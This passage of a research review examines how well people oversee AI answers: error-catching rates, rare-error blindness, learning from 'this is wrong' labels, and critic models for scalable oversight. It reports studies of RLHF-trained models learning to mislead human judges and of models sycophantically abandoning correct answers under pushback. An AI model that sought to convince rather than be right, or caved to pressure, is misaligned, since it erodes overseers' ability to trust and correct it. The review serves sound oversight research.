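Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied people further from their own field. They gave 106 freelancers 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated how likely each option was to be correct. They then saw an answer from the language model GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and gave a new estimate. After about 20 minutes of online research without AI, they gave a final estimate. Half of them received a list of AI-written questions to guide their research.

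GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. Participants answered 73% correctly with the guiding questions and 74% without them, so they would have done slightly better by accepting every GPT-4 answer. Their research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer when it was right and, by a smaller amount, when it was wrong.

Given these averages, fewer than half of the participants' rejections were correct. With two options, rejecting the AI's answer means choosing the other one, which gains a mark if the AI was wrong and loses one if it was right. Participants scored slightly below the AI, so they must have rejected slightly more right answers than wrong ones. The averages don't show how often they rejected answers, but if they rejected 12% of the right ones, for example, they caught only about 30% of the wrong ones, and about 45% of their rejections were correct. That is better than the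 25% expected from rejecting at random, but not good enough to improve the score.

A judge with the same rates as the *EduPanel* experts would do better. On questions with two options, that judge would raise accuracy by overruling the answers they rejected, as long as the AI was wrong more than about 19% of the time. Below that, accepting every answer would be more accurate.

Many of the freelancers explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. One wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." But a layperson has little chance of finding a subtle error about surgery in 20 minutes, so finding nothing was weak evidence that the AI was right. GPT-4's guiding questions didn't solve this problem. For the 12 answers that GPT-4 got wrong, specialists later judged that only 39% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

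Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias. That is plausible, since people who weigh evidence correctly should on average become less confident in a wrong answer as they learn more about it. But easily found web pages may also mislead people on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. Every participant saw the AI's answer before starting their research, so there is no comparison group of people who did the same research without seeing it.

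People can also appear to supervise an AI well without catching any of its errors. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations about factual exam questions. Those that ended in a right answer had 4.5 turns on average, against 5.6 for those that ended in a wrong one, and people did best when they didn't talk to the model at all. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants answered the questions they knew and otherwise accepted the model's answer. (Harder questions may also simply lead to longer conversations.)

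This strategy works as long as people know some things that the model gets wrong. Its benefit shrinks as the model improves, because it gives people no way to notice errors on the questions where they defer. Recchia and colleagues ran a separate experiment with questions chosen so that few participants would know the answers. People who freely questioned an older model were right 69% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone.

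### Two candidate answers

If people accept an AI's answer too readily, showing them an alternative might make them compare the two. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using questions where GPT-5-mini's reported confidence was lowest. Lay participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, and then gave their own answer.

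On the 122 test questions, people without help were right 28.4% of the time. People who saw the two candidate answers were right 38.3% of the time, about the same as the model (37.7%). Seeing the candidates raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right (p = 0.006) and by 5.3 points on questions it got wrong, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.213). About two thirds of the total improvement therefore came from people adopting the model's correct answers.

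Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance, meaning that people rely on the AI's answer more than its accuracy warrants. The numbers alone are weaker evidence for that than they appear. The 5.3-point gain may be real, and when the model's first answer was wrong, the display could help directly only if the second was right. Xu and colleagues also observed that participants tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct, which is stronger evidence of over-reliance. Wrong suggestions also did more harm on tedious tasks, where participants used them as a shortcut instead of checking the text.

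Besides over-relying on the model, people often don't know the answer themselves. On a larger set of 952 questions, the model got 31% wrong. Only 8.9% of the set were questions that the model got wrong and most unaided participants got right, so people could have corrected fewer than a third of the model's errors from what they knew. Xu and colleagues tried to find these cases by comparing the model's confidence with people's, but the model was about as confident when wrong as when right, and the method gained only 0.4 percentage points over the model alone.

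People did better than the model on only one of the eight sets of questions, a deception-detection test called Hidden Agenda, and only by one question out of 60. On that test, they recognised the tricks that manipulative people use, while the model was better at recognising technical threats. Laypeople know much more about manipulation than about graduate-level physics, so this fits the chess study, in which stronger players were better at spotting bad lines because they knew more about the game.

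### Is a strict AI easier to correct than a lenient one?

An AI system that checks people's work can err by finding faults that aren't there or by missing real ones. Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, studied 11 teaching assistants who used such a system to grade economics essays at the University of Michigan. For each item in the grading scheme, the AI judged whether the essay met it and highlighted the relevant sentences. The teaching assistants could reverse any judgment.

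The assistants reversed 11.3% of the AI's roughly 24,000 judgments. To check the AI's accuracy, Lu and colleagues had an expert mark 60 essays independently, and the expert disagreed with the AI on 15.4% of the items. If the expert was right and those essays were typical, the assistants left at least a quarter of the AI's errors uncorrected, even if every reversal was justified. Some of the expert's disagreements with the AI were probably over borderline cases, since the assistants' own standards varied a good deal. The assistants reversed more than four judgments per essay on the first assignment but about 0.7 on the second, which the instructors thought had a clearer grading scheme.

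In interviews, several assistants said that the AI tended to be too strict and that they preferred this to leniency. They found a false alarm easier to verify than a missed problem. As one put it, "If it said it was good when it wasn't, I might skip over something." These are the assistants' own impressions, and Lu and colleagues did not measure whether the assistants corrected strict errors more often than lenient ones.

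The *EduPanel* experts did the opposite, catching 51% of the scores that the researchers had made too generous but only 40% of those they had made too harsh. That comparison rests on nine generous errors and 17 harsh ones, which may also have differed in size, so it can't refute the finding about the assistants. The difference between the tasks could also explain the conflict. An assistant can disprove the AI's claim that an essay never mentions substitutes by finding one sentence that does, but no single moment in a video can disprove a claim that its pacing is poor. A strict AI may be easier to correct than a generous one mainly when a single example can disprove its complaints.

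The assistants were also well placed to find that example. All of them had earned top grades in the course, and they said they judged each item for themselves before looking at the AI's verdict. A grader who didn't know what substitutes are might accept a false complaint as readily as false praise.

### Does training on human feedback make errors harder to catch?

The catch rate also depends on how convincing the errors are. Wen and colleagues gave people 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether a language model's output was correct, using outputs from before and after the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The tasks were questions about long stories (QuALITY) and programming problems (APPS). After RLHF, the rate at which people accepted wrong outputs rose by 24.1% on the story questions and 18.3% on the programming problems, although the model had not become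 better at either task.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code and found serious faults in the training. The program cut the stories so short that in 86 to 88% of cases the model could not have worked out the right answer. The reward model didn't see the story at all. The language model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing. The program also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

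Chandna and colleagues reran one version of the story training with full stories, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. They then went back to shortened stories but kept the other changes. The model learned little, but it didn't repeat the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell. So the shortened stories can't be the whole explanation, and the original result seems to depend on details of the set-up. They didn't repeat the part of the study in which people judged the outputs.

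Despite this criticism, people did accept more wrong answers from the model that Wen and colleagues had trained. This remains a warning about rewarding a model for convincing people when it has no means of being right. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary training, in which the model usually has the information it needs. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

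### When the judge is wrong

So far the main danger has been accepting too much. As AI systems overtake their judges, wrongful rejections become more common. Several of GPT-6 Astra's physics answers first looked wrong only because of errors in the reference solutions, which came from the specialists who had set the problems. (Astra made wrongful rejections too. Working without web search, it dismissed two solvable problems as impossible.)

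*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun et al., 2026) examined such rejections on a larger scale. Physicists re-examined questions from widely used tests where the official marking had rejected every attempt by the model GPT-5.6-Sol. They reviewed 152 of these cases from three tests built from published exercises and exams, and found that the model was at fault in only four. In the other 148, the question, the official solution or the marking was wrong.

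That failure rate for rejections is very high, but human judgment accounts for only part of it. Many of the mistakes came from marking software that failed to recognise equivalent formulas. One program gave the model no credit for a rope tension of *P*/(3√6) because the official answer was √6*P*/18, which is the same quantity. The UGPhysics test is more relevant to human error. There, 18 of the 22 rejections came from faults in the questions or official solutions, three from the marking and one from the model. Some of those 18 involved ambiguous questions, where an answer can't be clearly marked right or wrong.

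The physicists reviewed only rejected answers, so their work doesn't show how many wrong answers the tests accepted. They also dropped many flawed questions before calculating new scores. On the physics questions in the test Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, but the number of questions fell from 202 to 116.

If a judge is less accurate than the AI, most of the judge's rejections will be mistaken, even without any bias against the AI. Suppose an AI is wrong on 20 of 1,000 questions and an expert's answer key is wrong on 100. If their errors are independent and they never give the same wrong answer, they will disagree on 118 questions, and the AI will be wrong on 20 of those. An expert who rejects every answer that differs from the key will therefore be mistaken in 98 of 118 rejections, or 83%. The 882 answers that match the key will all be right.

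People who could not have produced an answer have no correct answer to check the AI's against, but they can still reject the AI's answer because it conflicts with something they believe. If the AI is right more often than they are on that subject, they are more likely to be the one who is wrong when the two disagree.

### Why people miss rare errors more often

Better AI systems also make each remaining error harder to catch, just because errors are rarer. Psychologists have studied this effect in visual search, where people look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, and say whether it is there. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first experiment of this kind, by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

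People are more likely to miss targets when they are rare, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that it also occurs in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and that drivers are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards become rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer.

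One cause is a shift in response bias, which can be perfectly reasonable. Take a judge with the same d' as the *EduPanel* experts, about 1.1, who wants to give as many correct verdicts as possible:

| Share of answers that are wrong | Wrong answers the judge should catch | Right answers the judge should reject |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71% | 29% |
| 10% | 8% | 0.6% |

As in lie detection, a judge with limited skill does best by relying heavily on the base rate. A quarter of the scores in *EduPanel* were wrong, and the best cut-off would have caught about a third of those errors. The experts caught 44%, so they were not too lenient by this standard. But the calculation treats missing an error and rejecting a right answer as equally bad. If missing an error is nine times as bad, a judge should be as strict when a tenth of the answers are wrong as they would be if half were wrong and both mistakes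 were equally bad. A judge who is used to accepting nearly everything may not make that adjustment.

People also search less carefully for things they seldom find. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* explains that observers can get into the habit of answering "absent" before they have looked properly. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time, and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention. Unlike a change of cut-off, a lapse of attention has no benefit, because people who aren't really looking can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

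The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each response, increased the share of rare targets that people found. It also led to more false alarms, so at least part of the gain may have come from people saying "present" more readily. In breast screening, adding cases known to contain a target did not improve detection over having two people screen each image.

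Feedback seems to matter in other tasks too. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) asked 254 Czech speakers which of two texts a person had written. Without feedback, participants made the most errors when they felt most confident. Immediate feedback largely corrected this and made participants more accurate. People who check AI answers on subjects they don't know rarely get such feedback, because someone would first have to establish the right answer.

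Visual search differs from reading an argument, and none of these experiments on AI answers varied how many answers were wrong. About a quarter were wrong in both the *EduPanel* and GPT-4 experiments, a much higher error rate than Astra's on the physics problems. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, note that targets appear in well under 1% of cases in cancer screening and airport baggage checks. People checking an AI system that is right 99% of the time would also encounter errors rarely. If the low-prevalence effect carries over to text, people will catch a smaller share of errors in everyday use than they did in these experiments.

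If people miss errors because they have become more reluctant to reject, though, the rejections they still make may be more trustworthy. If a tenth of answers were wrong, only 33% of rejections would be correct at the *EduPanel* experts' original rates. The cut-off in the second row of the table would raise this to about 60%, but the judge would miss more than nine in ten errors.

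## Can an AI system be tested and trained on "this is wrong" labels alone?

Even a trustworthy rejection doesn't reveal the right answer. Developers want to measure how often an AI system is right and train it to be right more often, and both seem to require right answers. Yin and colleagues show that rejections can meet much of this need, provided the people giving them almost never reject a right answer.

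### Estimating accuracy from rejections

For a medical question with four options, each from a different specialty, Yin and colleagues pick one of the four specialties at random and ask a specialist in it only whether the answer lies in that field. A "yes" produces an ordinary label, which names the right answer, and a "no" produces a complementary label, which rules out one option. They call the method partitioned human supervision because each specialist has to know only one part of the subject.

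Suppose that an AI system answers questions with *K* options and is right on a share *A* of them. When it is right, it never picks the option that the specialist rejected. When it is wrong, it picks one of the *K* − 1 wrong options. The specialist has rejected one of these at random, so the two match one time in *K* − 1. The share of questions on which the system avoids the rejected option is therefore

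*q* = 1 − (1 − *A*)/(*K* − 1)

and solving for *A* gives

*A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2)

If a system picks the rejected option on 67 of 1,000 four-option questions, *q* is 0.933 and the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.933 − 2, or 0.80. Each match counts as three errors, because two-thirds of errors are options that nobody rejected.

The random choice of specialist is essential. If specialists could choose which option to rule out, they might favour easy eliminations, as the crowd workers did with photographs. No system would pick those options, so a poor system would look nearly perfect. Asking specialists for the most tempting wrong option would make systems look worse than they are.

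### How many rejections replace one right answer?

Because each match counts as several errors, a few chance matches can change the estimate a lot. With *n* labels, its variance is *A*(1 − *A*)/*n* for ordinary labels and (*A* + *K* − 2)(1 − *A*)/*n* for complementary ones. For the same precision, developers need 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* complementary labels for every ordinary label.

| Options | Accuracy of the system | Rejections needed per ordinary label |
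|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 3.5 |
| 4 | 40% | 6 |
| 10 | 80% | 11 |
| 16 | 20% | 71 |

The method needs the fewest replies when the questions have few options and the system is already accurate. It can need fewer still if developers also use the specialists' "yes" replies, which make up a quarter of all replies when there are four options. In that case, if the system is 80% accurate, about 2.2 replies, counting both kinds and weighting them by their precision, are as informative as one ordinary label.

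If specialists are reliable when they say "yes" as well as when they say "no", developers can test a single system with even fewer replies by putting each question to the specialist whose field matches the system's answer. Each reply then shows whether the system is right, so it is worth one ordinary label. With random assignment, however, developers can collect the labels once and use them to test any number of systems.

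### Tests with perfect specialists

Yin and colleagues tried the estimator on four sets of multiple-choice questions, using OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano, or GPT-4.1-nano for mathematics. They drew 300 ordinary and 300 complementary labels per set (120 of each for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions) and repeated this three times. They also combined the two kinds of label, weighting each by its precision, with *K* − 1 complementary labels for every ordinary one. The table gives the average accuracy estimates in percent.

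| Questions | Options | Accuracy on the full set | Ordinary labels | Same number of rejections | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 10 | 78.0 | 78.3 | 77.0 | 78.0 |
| MedQA (medical licensing) | 4 | 92.7 | 92.9 | 92.7 | 91.9 |
| GPQA | 4 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 59.2 | 65.1 |
| MATH | 5 | 44.2 | 47.6 | 48.4 | 44.9 |
| MATH, with written reasoning | 5 | 83.9 | 84.9 | 80.4 | 83.9 |

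The averages for rejections make single estimates look more reliable than they are. On MMLU-Pro, the three estimates that averaged 77.0 had a standard deviation of 12.5 points, so a developer with a single batch of 300 rejections could easily have been off by ten points. The mixture of rejections and ordinary labels missed the full-set accuracy by 1.4 points on average, compared with 1.9 for ordinary labels alone. A second way of combining the labels, by maximum likelihood, did about equally well.

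Two other datasets came closer to the division of labour that Yin and colleagues have in mind. In one, the model assigned Japanese financial reports to 16 industries and was right only about a fifth of the time. With the original 496 reports, rejections alone gave an accuracy estimate of 11% with a standard error of 16 points, which is too imprecise to be useful. In the other, a larger set of medical abstracts that the model sorted by type of disease, rejections gave an estimate of 68.8% and ordinary labels 70.4%, each with a standard error of about one point.

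In these tests, Yin and colleagues took the right answers from the answer keys and generated the rejections by computer, because collecting real judgments from specialists on tasks beyond any one expert would have been too costly. The results confirm that the arithmetic works when every rejection is correct, but they provide no evidence about how often a cardiologist who says "not the heart" is right.

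### When specialists reject the right answer

Yin and colleagues mention noisy and biased labels as something for later work to handle, but the effect of simple mistakes is easy to calculate. Suppose that a share *e* of the rejected options are in fact right, and that these mistakes have nothing to do with the system's answers. The estimate then comes out, on average, as

*A* − *e*(*KA* − 1)

With four options and a true accuracy of 0.80, an *e* of 4% lowers the estimate to about 0.71. Crowd workers rejected the true class of simple photographs at close to this rate, so 4% is not pessimistic. The drop is so large because the formula counts three errors each time a specialist rejects a right answer that the system gave.

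An *e* of 4% is also possible when specialists wrongly reject far more than 4% of the cases in their own field. Out of 400 four-option questions, about 100 go to the specialist whose field contains the answer. If these specialists wrongly reject 12 of the 100, and specialists correctly reject the other 300, then 12 of the 312 rejections, or 3.8%, are mistaken. A 12% rate of wrongful rejection is plausible, since the teachers in *EduPanel* rejected 10% of the AI system's correct scores.

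Collecting more labels doesn't solve this problem. With 10,000 rejections, the standard error falls below one point, but the estimate is still about nine points too low. The mistakes shrink the differences between systems but preserve their order, as long as *e* is below 1/*K* and the same for every system. Systems with true accuracies of 80% and 90% would get estimates of 71% and 80%, so a developer could still tell which is better. A developer who knows *e*, for example from including cases with known answers, can also calculate the true accuracy from the estimate.

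The problem is worse if specialists and the system make mistakes on the same cases. For example, a heart attack with unusual symptoms may mislead both a cardiologist and an AI. If specialists wrongly reject only cases that the system also gets wrong, the same 4% of mistaken rejections raises the estimate from 0.80 to 0.84. The estimate would then be most inflated for the system that shares the most errors with the specialists, which could also change how systems rank.

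### Choosing between systems

An accuracy estimate can also guide the design of a system. Yin and colleagues used two existing search programs, ADAS and AFlow, in which a language model proposes workflows for answering questions and keeps those that score well. They replaced the usual score with one based on complementary labels. The resulting workflows beat hand-designed ones on GPQA, MATH and the medical abstracts. For the abstracts, the workflow ADAS found lists the medical principles in the text and then classifies the disease from that list.

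This result is promising but noisy. Yin and colleagues ran each search with the raw share *q* and with the corrected accuracy, and reported whichever did better. The corrected accuracy rises linearly with *q*, so on the same labels both scores rank any set of workflows the same way. Yet ADAS reached 67.8% on the abstracts with one score and 61.6% with the other, and 42.4% and 47.2% respectively on GPQA. Yin and colleagues blame the correction for amplifying noise, but it amplifies real differences equally. It seems more likely that the search's results vary by several points from run to run, or that the size of the scores affects the model proposing the workflows.

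The labels themselves made the accuracy estimates noisy. If each of the 88 GPQA questions that guided the search had one rejection, the estimated accuracy of a workflow that is right 47% of the time would have a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

### Learning from the wrong class

Rejections can also train a system directly. In 2017, Takashi Ishida and colleagues showed how to train a classifier using only complementary labels, each of which names a class the example does not belong to. If thousands of cat photographs are each given such a label at random, every other class will appear about equally often, but "cat" will never appear. A classifier that learns to treat similar pictures alike can therefore identify the right class as the one missing from the labels.

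Like the accuracy estimate, the method relies on the fact that the error rate equals *K* − 1 times the share of cases in which the classifier picks the rejected class. Training adjusts the classifier to reduce a graded version of this quantity. According to Wang and colleagues, the original version tended to overfit, meaning that the classifier fitted chance patterns in its training labels, and later researchers changed the formula to prevent this.

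Wang and colleagues found that image classifiers learned less well from their crowd workers' complementary labels than from computer-generated ones. With ten classes, a standard method reached 64% accuracy when trained on the computer-generated labels and 35% when trained on the human ones. With 20 classes, it reached 22% and 8%, and the 8% was barely better than guessing. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the loss to mistaken labels.

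A few mistakes may do so much harm because they narrow the gap between right and wrong classes that the classifier has to detect. With 20 classes and no mistakes, each wrong class should receive 1/19 of the labels, or 5.3%, and the right class none. Wang and colleagues' workers rejected the right class 2.8% of the time, which cuts that gap by about half. The workers also avoided some wrong classes. If they seldom rejected "dog" for a picture of a cat, "dog" could easily be rejected less often than "cat", and the classifier would learn the wrong answer.

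Knowing how workers choose labels helps in some cases. When Wang and colleagues gave the method a table of how often workers chose each label for each true class, accuracy with 20 classes rose from 8% to 20%, close to its accuracy with computer-generated labels. With ten classes it rose only from 35% to 38%. Making such a table requires some pictures whose true class is known, so the classifier no longer learns from rejections alone.

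With 100 classes, the usual methods reach only 5 to 7% accuracy, even when every label is correct and chosen at random. Mai and colleagues raised this to 46% by sorting similar pictures into groups and offering the annotator the same four labels for every picture in a group, instead of random ones. In the ideal case, where each group is one class, only about four of the 100 classes could have produced a given label, so the label carries far more information than ruling out one class would. But most of that information comes from the grouping, which in practice relied on a network that others had already trained. The annotators were also AI models, so the result shows that complementary labels can be more useful when they are collected this way, but it is little evidence about how people reject wrong answers.

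### Penalising a language model's mistakes

A language model needs less information from each rejection because it already tends to produce plausible answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each final answer, and training makes right attempts more likely and wrong ones less likely. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a model only on rewards for right answers and another only on penalties for wrong ones.

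The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, on the MATH test problems.

| Training | Right on a single attempt | Right at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Rewards only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Penalties only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Both (a standard method, PPO) | 76.6% | 96.3% |

Training with penalties alone worked nearly as well as the full method. It also preserved the variety of the model's attempts, whereas the model trained only with rewards solved fewer problems in 256 attempts than it had before training.

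Zhu and colleagues explain this by showing how a penalty affects each token, the unit of text a model produces in one step. Suppose the model gives "6" a probability of 50%, "7" 30% and "2" 15%, and it chooses "6" and gets the problem wrong. The penalty lowers the score of "6" and raises the scores of the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities, so "7" gains twice as much as "2", and absurd continuations gain almost nothing. If the model was nearly certain of the token it chose, as with ordinary grammar, the penalty hardly changes that token's score. The penalties for a mistake end once the model no longer makes it.

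So the rejection only has to make the model's top-ranked answer less likely, and the model's existing ranking determines which answer replaces it. An image classifier trained from scratch has no such ranking, which is probably why it learns so little from the same kind of label. For the same reason, penalties can't help much with a problem whose correct answer the model would never generate.

Zhu and colleagues mostly used Qwen models, which are known for strong mathematical reasoning. Performance declined after hundreds of steps of training with penalties alone, but adding rewards at a tenth of their usual weight prevented the decline. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) reports a more abrupt failure in training dominated by penalties. Of two runs with identical settings, one stayed fairly stable and the other collapsed after about 78 steps.

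The kind of mistake a model learns from also matters. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning, and cites earlier work in which models learned much more from near misses than from random errors. A judge outside the field is also least likely to catch near misses.

### Checks that can only reject

In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the program compared each answer with a key, so "right" and "wrong" were equally dependable. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, study checks that lack this balance, such as the example tests supplied with a programming problem. They measured how far to trust each verdict on answers from the small model Qwen3-4B:

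| Check | Rejections that are correct | Acceptances that are correct | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example tests, CodeContests | 100% | 79% | 91% |
| Example tests, TACO | 100% | 36% | 88% |
| Format and basic rules, logic puzzles | 100% | 27% | 35% |
| The model looks for errors in its own solution, OlympiadBench | 96% | 54% | 13% |

The first three checks have a logical advantage, because one counterexample is enough to show that an answer is wrong. In the last check, the model's rejections are trustworthy mainly because it makes so few. About half of the mathematics answers were wrong, and these figures imply that the model rejected 12.5% of the wrong ones and 0.5% of the right ones. Its d' is about 1.4, not much above that of the *EduPanel* experts, but its c is around −1.9, an extreme leaning towards acceptance. An equally skilled judge with no leaning would catch about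 76% of the errors, but only 76% of that judge's rejections would be correct.

That trade-off may be worthwhile when training on penalties alone, because the model is never rewarded for an error that the check missed. As a safeguard, Xu, He and colleagues let the model attempt each problem 16 times and scale the penalties by the share of attempts that pass the check. If none passes, they skip the problem, since penalties alone would only push the model away from its current answers without showing it which answers are better. The method therefore still uses acceptances, but only by counting them.

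Across five sets of problems, training with penalties only raised the share that Qwen3-4B solved at least once in 16 attempts from 46.9% to 52.9%, compared with 48.9% for GRPO, a standard method that also rewards acceptances. The advantage was smallest in mathematics, where the check caught few errors. But someone who asks for one answer would be better off with the model trained with GRPO, even though it learned from unreliable acceptances. On the CodeContests programming problems, GRPO raised the share of right first answers from 25% to 37%, while the penalties-only method raised it only to 27%. With 512 attempts, the penalties-only method was ahead, at 67% to GRPO's 49%.

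It is also unclear whether missed errors generally do more harm than wrongful rejections. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained a model on programming tasks while randomly corrupting the verdicts. When half of the right programs failed the check and 5% of the wrong ones passed, the model's best score was 0.896. With the two rates swapped, it was 0.878, and with both at 5%, it was 0.892. These are mostly single runs, and the paper concludes that they don't establish that either error is generally preferable. But random errors tend to cancel out over many attempts, whereas a weak test accepts the same shortcut every time, and so might a human judge who doesn't know the subject.

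### What happens when a person tells a model it is wrong?

A user who rejects an answer in conversation doesn't retrain the model, but does expect a better answer. Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, tested whether rejection improved the answers of an 8-billion-parameter model they had trained to predict the product of a chemical reaction. After its first answer to each of 5,000 questions, they told it the answer was wrong, whether or not it was. At three stages of training, the model abandoned 22 to 32% of its right answers and corrected about 6% of its wrong ones. When they neutrally asked it to review its answer instead, it abandoned only 3 to 6% of the right ones.

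Aneesh and colleagues conclude that the model treats the message as an order to change its answer rather than as evidence. Their control condition supports this. When the fully trained model answered again from scratch without being told it was wrong, it corrected 17% of its wrong answers, almost three times as many as when it was told.

Real users don't reject answers blindly, so these figures are most useful for working out how often rejections must be correct to help. If the model drops a share *d* of the right answers that people reject and repairs a share *r* of the wrong ones, rejecting increases the number of right answers only when more than *d*/(*d* + *r*) of the rejections are correct. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) provides comparable figures for trivia questions.

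| Response to a rejection | Right answers lost | Wrong answers repaired | Rejections that must be correct to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the chemistry model it is wrong (final stage) | 32% | 6% | 83% |
| Let the chemistry model start again (final stage) | 25% | 17% | 59% |
| Challenge two small models on trivia | 42–43% | 13% | 77% |

In *EduPanel*, 59% of the experts' rejections were correct. At that rate, telling the chemistry model it was wrong would do more harm than good, and a fresh attempt would roughly break even. (This assumes that the model reacts in the same way to every challenge. It may give in more readily on answers that deserve rejection.)

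Larger models also give in to pushback. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking "Are you sure?" changed 4 to 11% of answers, and insisting on a false claim changed 15 to 34%. Even o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, wrongly gave in on 18% of trials.

Models don't always give in when told they are wrong. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) challenged Qwen3-4B without giving a reason and varied how long its reply could be. With at most 96 tokens, the challenge left accuracy unchanged or slightly lower. With 1,024 tokens, the model corrected 43% of its wrong answers, and its overall accuracy rose by 5.7 points. The chemistry model could write much longer replies but seldom used the space to reconsider, probably because it was trained on short examples that rarely included revisions. Being told only "this is wrong" therefore seems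 to help a model that can respond by checking its work.

A user who challenges an answer may not be able to tell whether the new answer is right. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) points out that a user who doubts a right answer is also the least equipped to notice that its replacement is wrong.

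## Does pointing out possible flaws help people judge?

A user who can't tell whether an answer is wrong may still be able to check a specific fault that someone else points out. All 12 experts in *EduPanel* missed the video's mistake about when cells copy their DNA, but once the AI system had flagged it, any of them could have confirmed it in a biology textbook. Many scalable oversight methods depend on this, because they have one AI system look for faults in another's answer and a person decide whether the faults are real.

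*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from programming. ChatGPT had to write a function that opens a file only if it is in the folder "/safedir". Its program checked whether the file's location began with "/safedir". A second model flagged that files in a folder with a similar name would also pass the check. Few beginners would think of this, but once it is pointed out, any of them can see that "/safedir2" also begins with "/safedir".

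### Is an objection easier to check than an answer?

Pointing out possible flaws helps only if people can judge an objection better than they can judge the answer itself. It helps less when the critic often objects to things that aren't wrong. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), five AI models reviewed flawed claims and always found something to criticise, but when one author checked 100 of these reviews, only 44 named the real flaw. If a critic objects to everything, the fact that it objected doesn't help the judge tell whether the answer is wrong, so the judge has to tell good objections from bad ones.

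The same critic can make one judge better at telling right answers from wrong ones and another judge worse, depending on how often each believes false objections. Suppose a judge is as skilled as the *EduPanel* experts and, unaided, catches 44% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones (a d' of about 1.1). A critic then objects to every answer and names the real flaw in half of the wrong ones. If the judge believes 90% of the real flaws and 30% of the false objections, and rejects an answer whenever they believe the objection, they catch 60% of wrong answers but also reject 30% of right ones, and d' falls to about 0.8. If the judge believed only 10% of the false objections, they would catch 50% of wrong answers and still reject 10% of right ones, and d' would rise to about 1.3.

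Some objections take as much expertise to check as the answer itself. The reviewers McAleese and colleagues hired typically had five years of experience with Python, but they sometimes didn't know the code library a program used. A layperson told that a surgeon should have tied off a different artery can't test the objection at all.

Errors can also be spread over many steps. If each of 20 steps in an argument is slightly exaggerated, the conclusion may be badly wrong even though no single step deserves rejection. McAleese and colleagues did not test bugs of this kind. In 2020 Beth Barnes and colleagues described a related problem, "obfuscated arguments", in which an argument is so long and complicated that even a capable critic who knows it is wrong can't locate the error.

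In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption directly with 32 graduates and five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. Some people solved the questions. Others read two solutions, criticised them and gave their own answer, and a third group also read two of these critiques. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% to 83% and then 91%. But people at the later stages had more of other people's work to draw on, so the researchers also compared the stages at equal total effort, by letting several people at the earlier stages vote. Judging critiques was then 0 to 4 percentage points more accurate than judging solutions. Since a single question is worth 1.6 points, this is weak evidence that critiques are easier to judge.

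They then replaced the human solutions and critiques with ones from two Qwen models. In the three comparisons with full results, adding AI critiques to the AI's solutions raised people's accuracy by 1.6 to 7.8 points. Adding critiques of those critiques then lowered it by 1.6 to 4.7 points. Each of these differences amounts to a few questions.

### Critics that find more bugs and invent more

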